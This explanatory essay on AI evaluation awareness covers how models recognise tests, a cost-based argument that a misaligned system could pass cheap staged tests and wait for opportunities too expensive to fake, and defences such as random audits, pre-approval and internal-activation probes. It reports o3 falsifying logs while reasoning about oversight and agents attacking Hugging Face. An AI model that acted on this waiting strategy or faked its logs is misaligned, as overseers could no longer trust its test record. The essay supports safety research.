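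A more basic limit is that simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method also relies on what people asked the previous model, and they may ask a more capable one for different things. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, which are the kind that models recognise most easily.

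### What a situation would cost to stage

Some researchers argue that better realism cannot solve the problem where it matters most. Even without finding a flaw in a test, a capable system could estimate the resources needed to fake its situation, and conclude that the situation is probably real if an evaluator could not supply them. If its aims conflicted with its developers', it could behave well in every situation that was easy to stage and wait for one that would take too many resources to fake.

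A written question about whether to seize control of a power grid takes very little work to produce. A realistic test of running the grid has to reproduce what comes with the job, such as years of maintenance records, live sensor readings, and colleagues who can be reached by phone. These details must also agree with one another. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs that could contradict each other, and a thousand facts form 499,500. The evaluator has to keep every pair consistent, because the system needs to find only a few contradictions to recognise the test.

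Suppose evaluators have $1 million, and AI systems will get 20 real opportunities to misbehave in a certain way. If a convincing fake costs $100, the evaluators can stage 10,000. A system that can't tell the real opportunities from the fakes should think that any one it faces has only a 0.2% chance of being real (20/10,020). If a fake costs $500,000, the evaluators can stage only two, and the chance rises to 91% (20/22). A system that misbehaves only when it puts the chance above 90% would pass all the cheap tests, so those results wouldn't show how it would act when an opportunity is expensive to fake, such as access to a power grid.

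*The Human Substitution Test* reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a competent person with an agenda in place of the AI. An exam can show whether a translator knows French, because the translator has no reason to hide it. Nobody relies on one to find out whether a cashier will steal, because a dishonest cashier would behave well while the examiner was there.

The argument assumes a system with lasting aims of its own and the patience to pass up smaller opportunities. Current models have shown little of that patience. At one stage of its training, o3 falsified the log in 95% of test runs while often reasoning about oversight, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A system waiting for a situation too expensive to fake would have done neither. This is evidence only about those models, because a patient successor would look the same as a well-behaved one.

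It also depends on the system judging costs accurately. GPT-5.2 mistook about one in twenty real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A system that makes such mistakes might pass up real opportunities to misbehave, or misbehave in a test because it wrongly thought the situation would be too expensive to stage. Even if a system correctly estimates a 91% chance that a situation is real, the remaining 9% chance of a trap could deter it if it has a lot to lose. Better judgment would weaken both of these protections.

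The premise about cost is the most doubtful, because the difficulty of making a convincing fake depends on who is making it. An AI company already has the internal records that an outside evaluator would have to invent. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' sessions with coding agents to build simulations. A language model supplied the output of the agent's tools, so the agent never touched a live system. At first, a second model that compared real and simulated work mistook the simulation for real work in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool output and read-only access to network services.

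This makes convincing tests practical for work that agents already do, at least for the company that uses them. It doesn't help much with the first agent to run a power grid, because there are no sessions from earlier agents to replay. The staging argument therefore holds best for new kinds of responsibility. In those cases, a clean test record is weak evidence that a capable system is safe, although a failure would still be a good reason not to trust it.

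### Checks that don't depend on a convincing test

Private and frequently replaced questions protect a test against leaks and tuning, but they do little to stop a system from recognising that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 identified both of OpenAI's private test sets as tests almost every time, because new questions still look like test questions. Replacing the questions also makes scores from different years harder to compare, unless testers run some of the same systems on both the old and new questions, as Zhu and colleagues recommend.

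Random checks during actual use do not require a convincing imitation of it. If a reviewer examines 1% of an agent's actions, chosen at random after the agent has taken them, the agent has no test to recognise. Provided that the reviewer can recognise misbehaviour, they have a 95% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 300 times (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only a 1% chance of catching one that misbehaves once. The harm may also be done before the review takes place.

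For rare and irreversible actions, approval beforehand is safer than inspection afterwards. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* notes that organisations protect themselves from dishonest employees by dividing duties, requiring a second signature and auditing the accounts. A bank could likewise let an agent prepare large transfers but not send them. These measures work whether or not the agent is honest, but they slow it down, and a hurried employee may approve a transfer without reading it.

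Researchers can also look inside a model for evidence that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings can be inspected. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, which they then looked for when the model read other text. In every model, this direction separated real users' messages from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

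The models rarely expressed this distinction in words. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the evaluator side, its responses mentioned testing more, so the signal can influence what a model writes.

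Li and colleagues cite other studies in which suppressing such signals changed how models behaved in safety tests. An evaluator could run a test with and without the suppression and treat any difference as a warning that good behaviour depends on recognising the test. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack for leading commercial models. Intervening too strongly can also damage the model, and one model that Heidari and colleagues studied sometimes returned empty answers.

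The signal is still unreliable. Real messages and benchmark questions differ in subject and style, and the signal may partly reflect those differences. With an AUROC of 0.7, it would also rank a real message as more test-like than a benchmark question in about three pairs out of ten, which is too often for a regulator to approve a model on that evidence alone.
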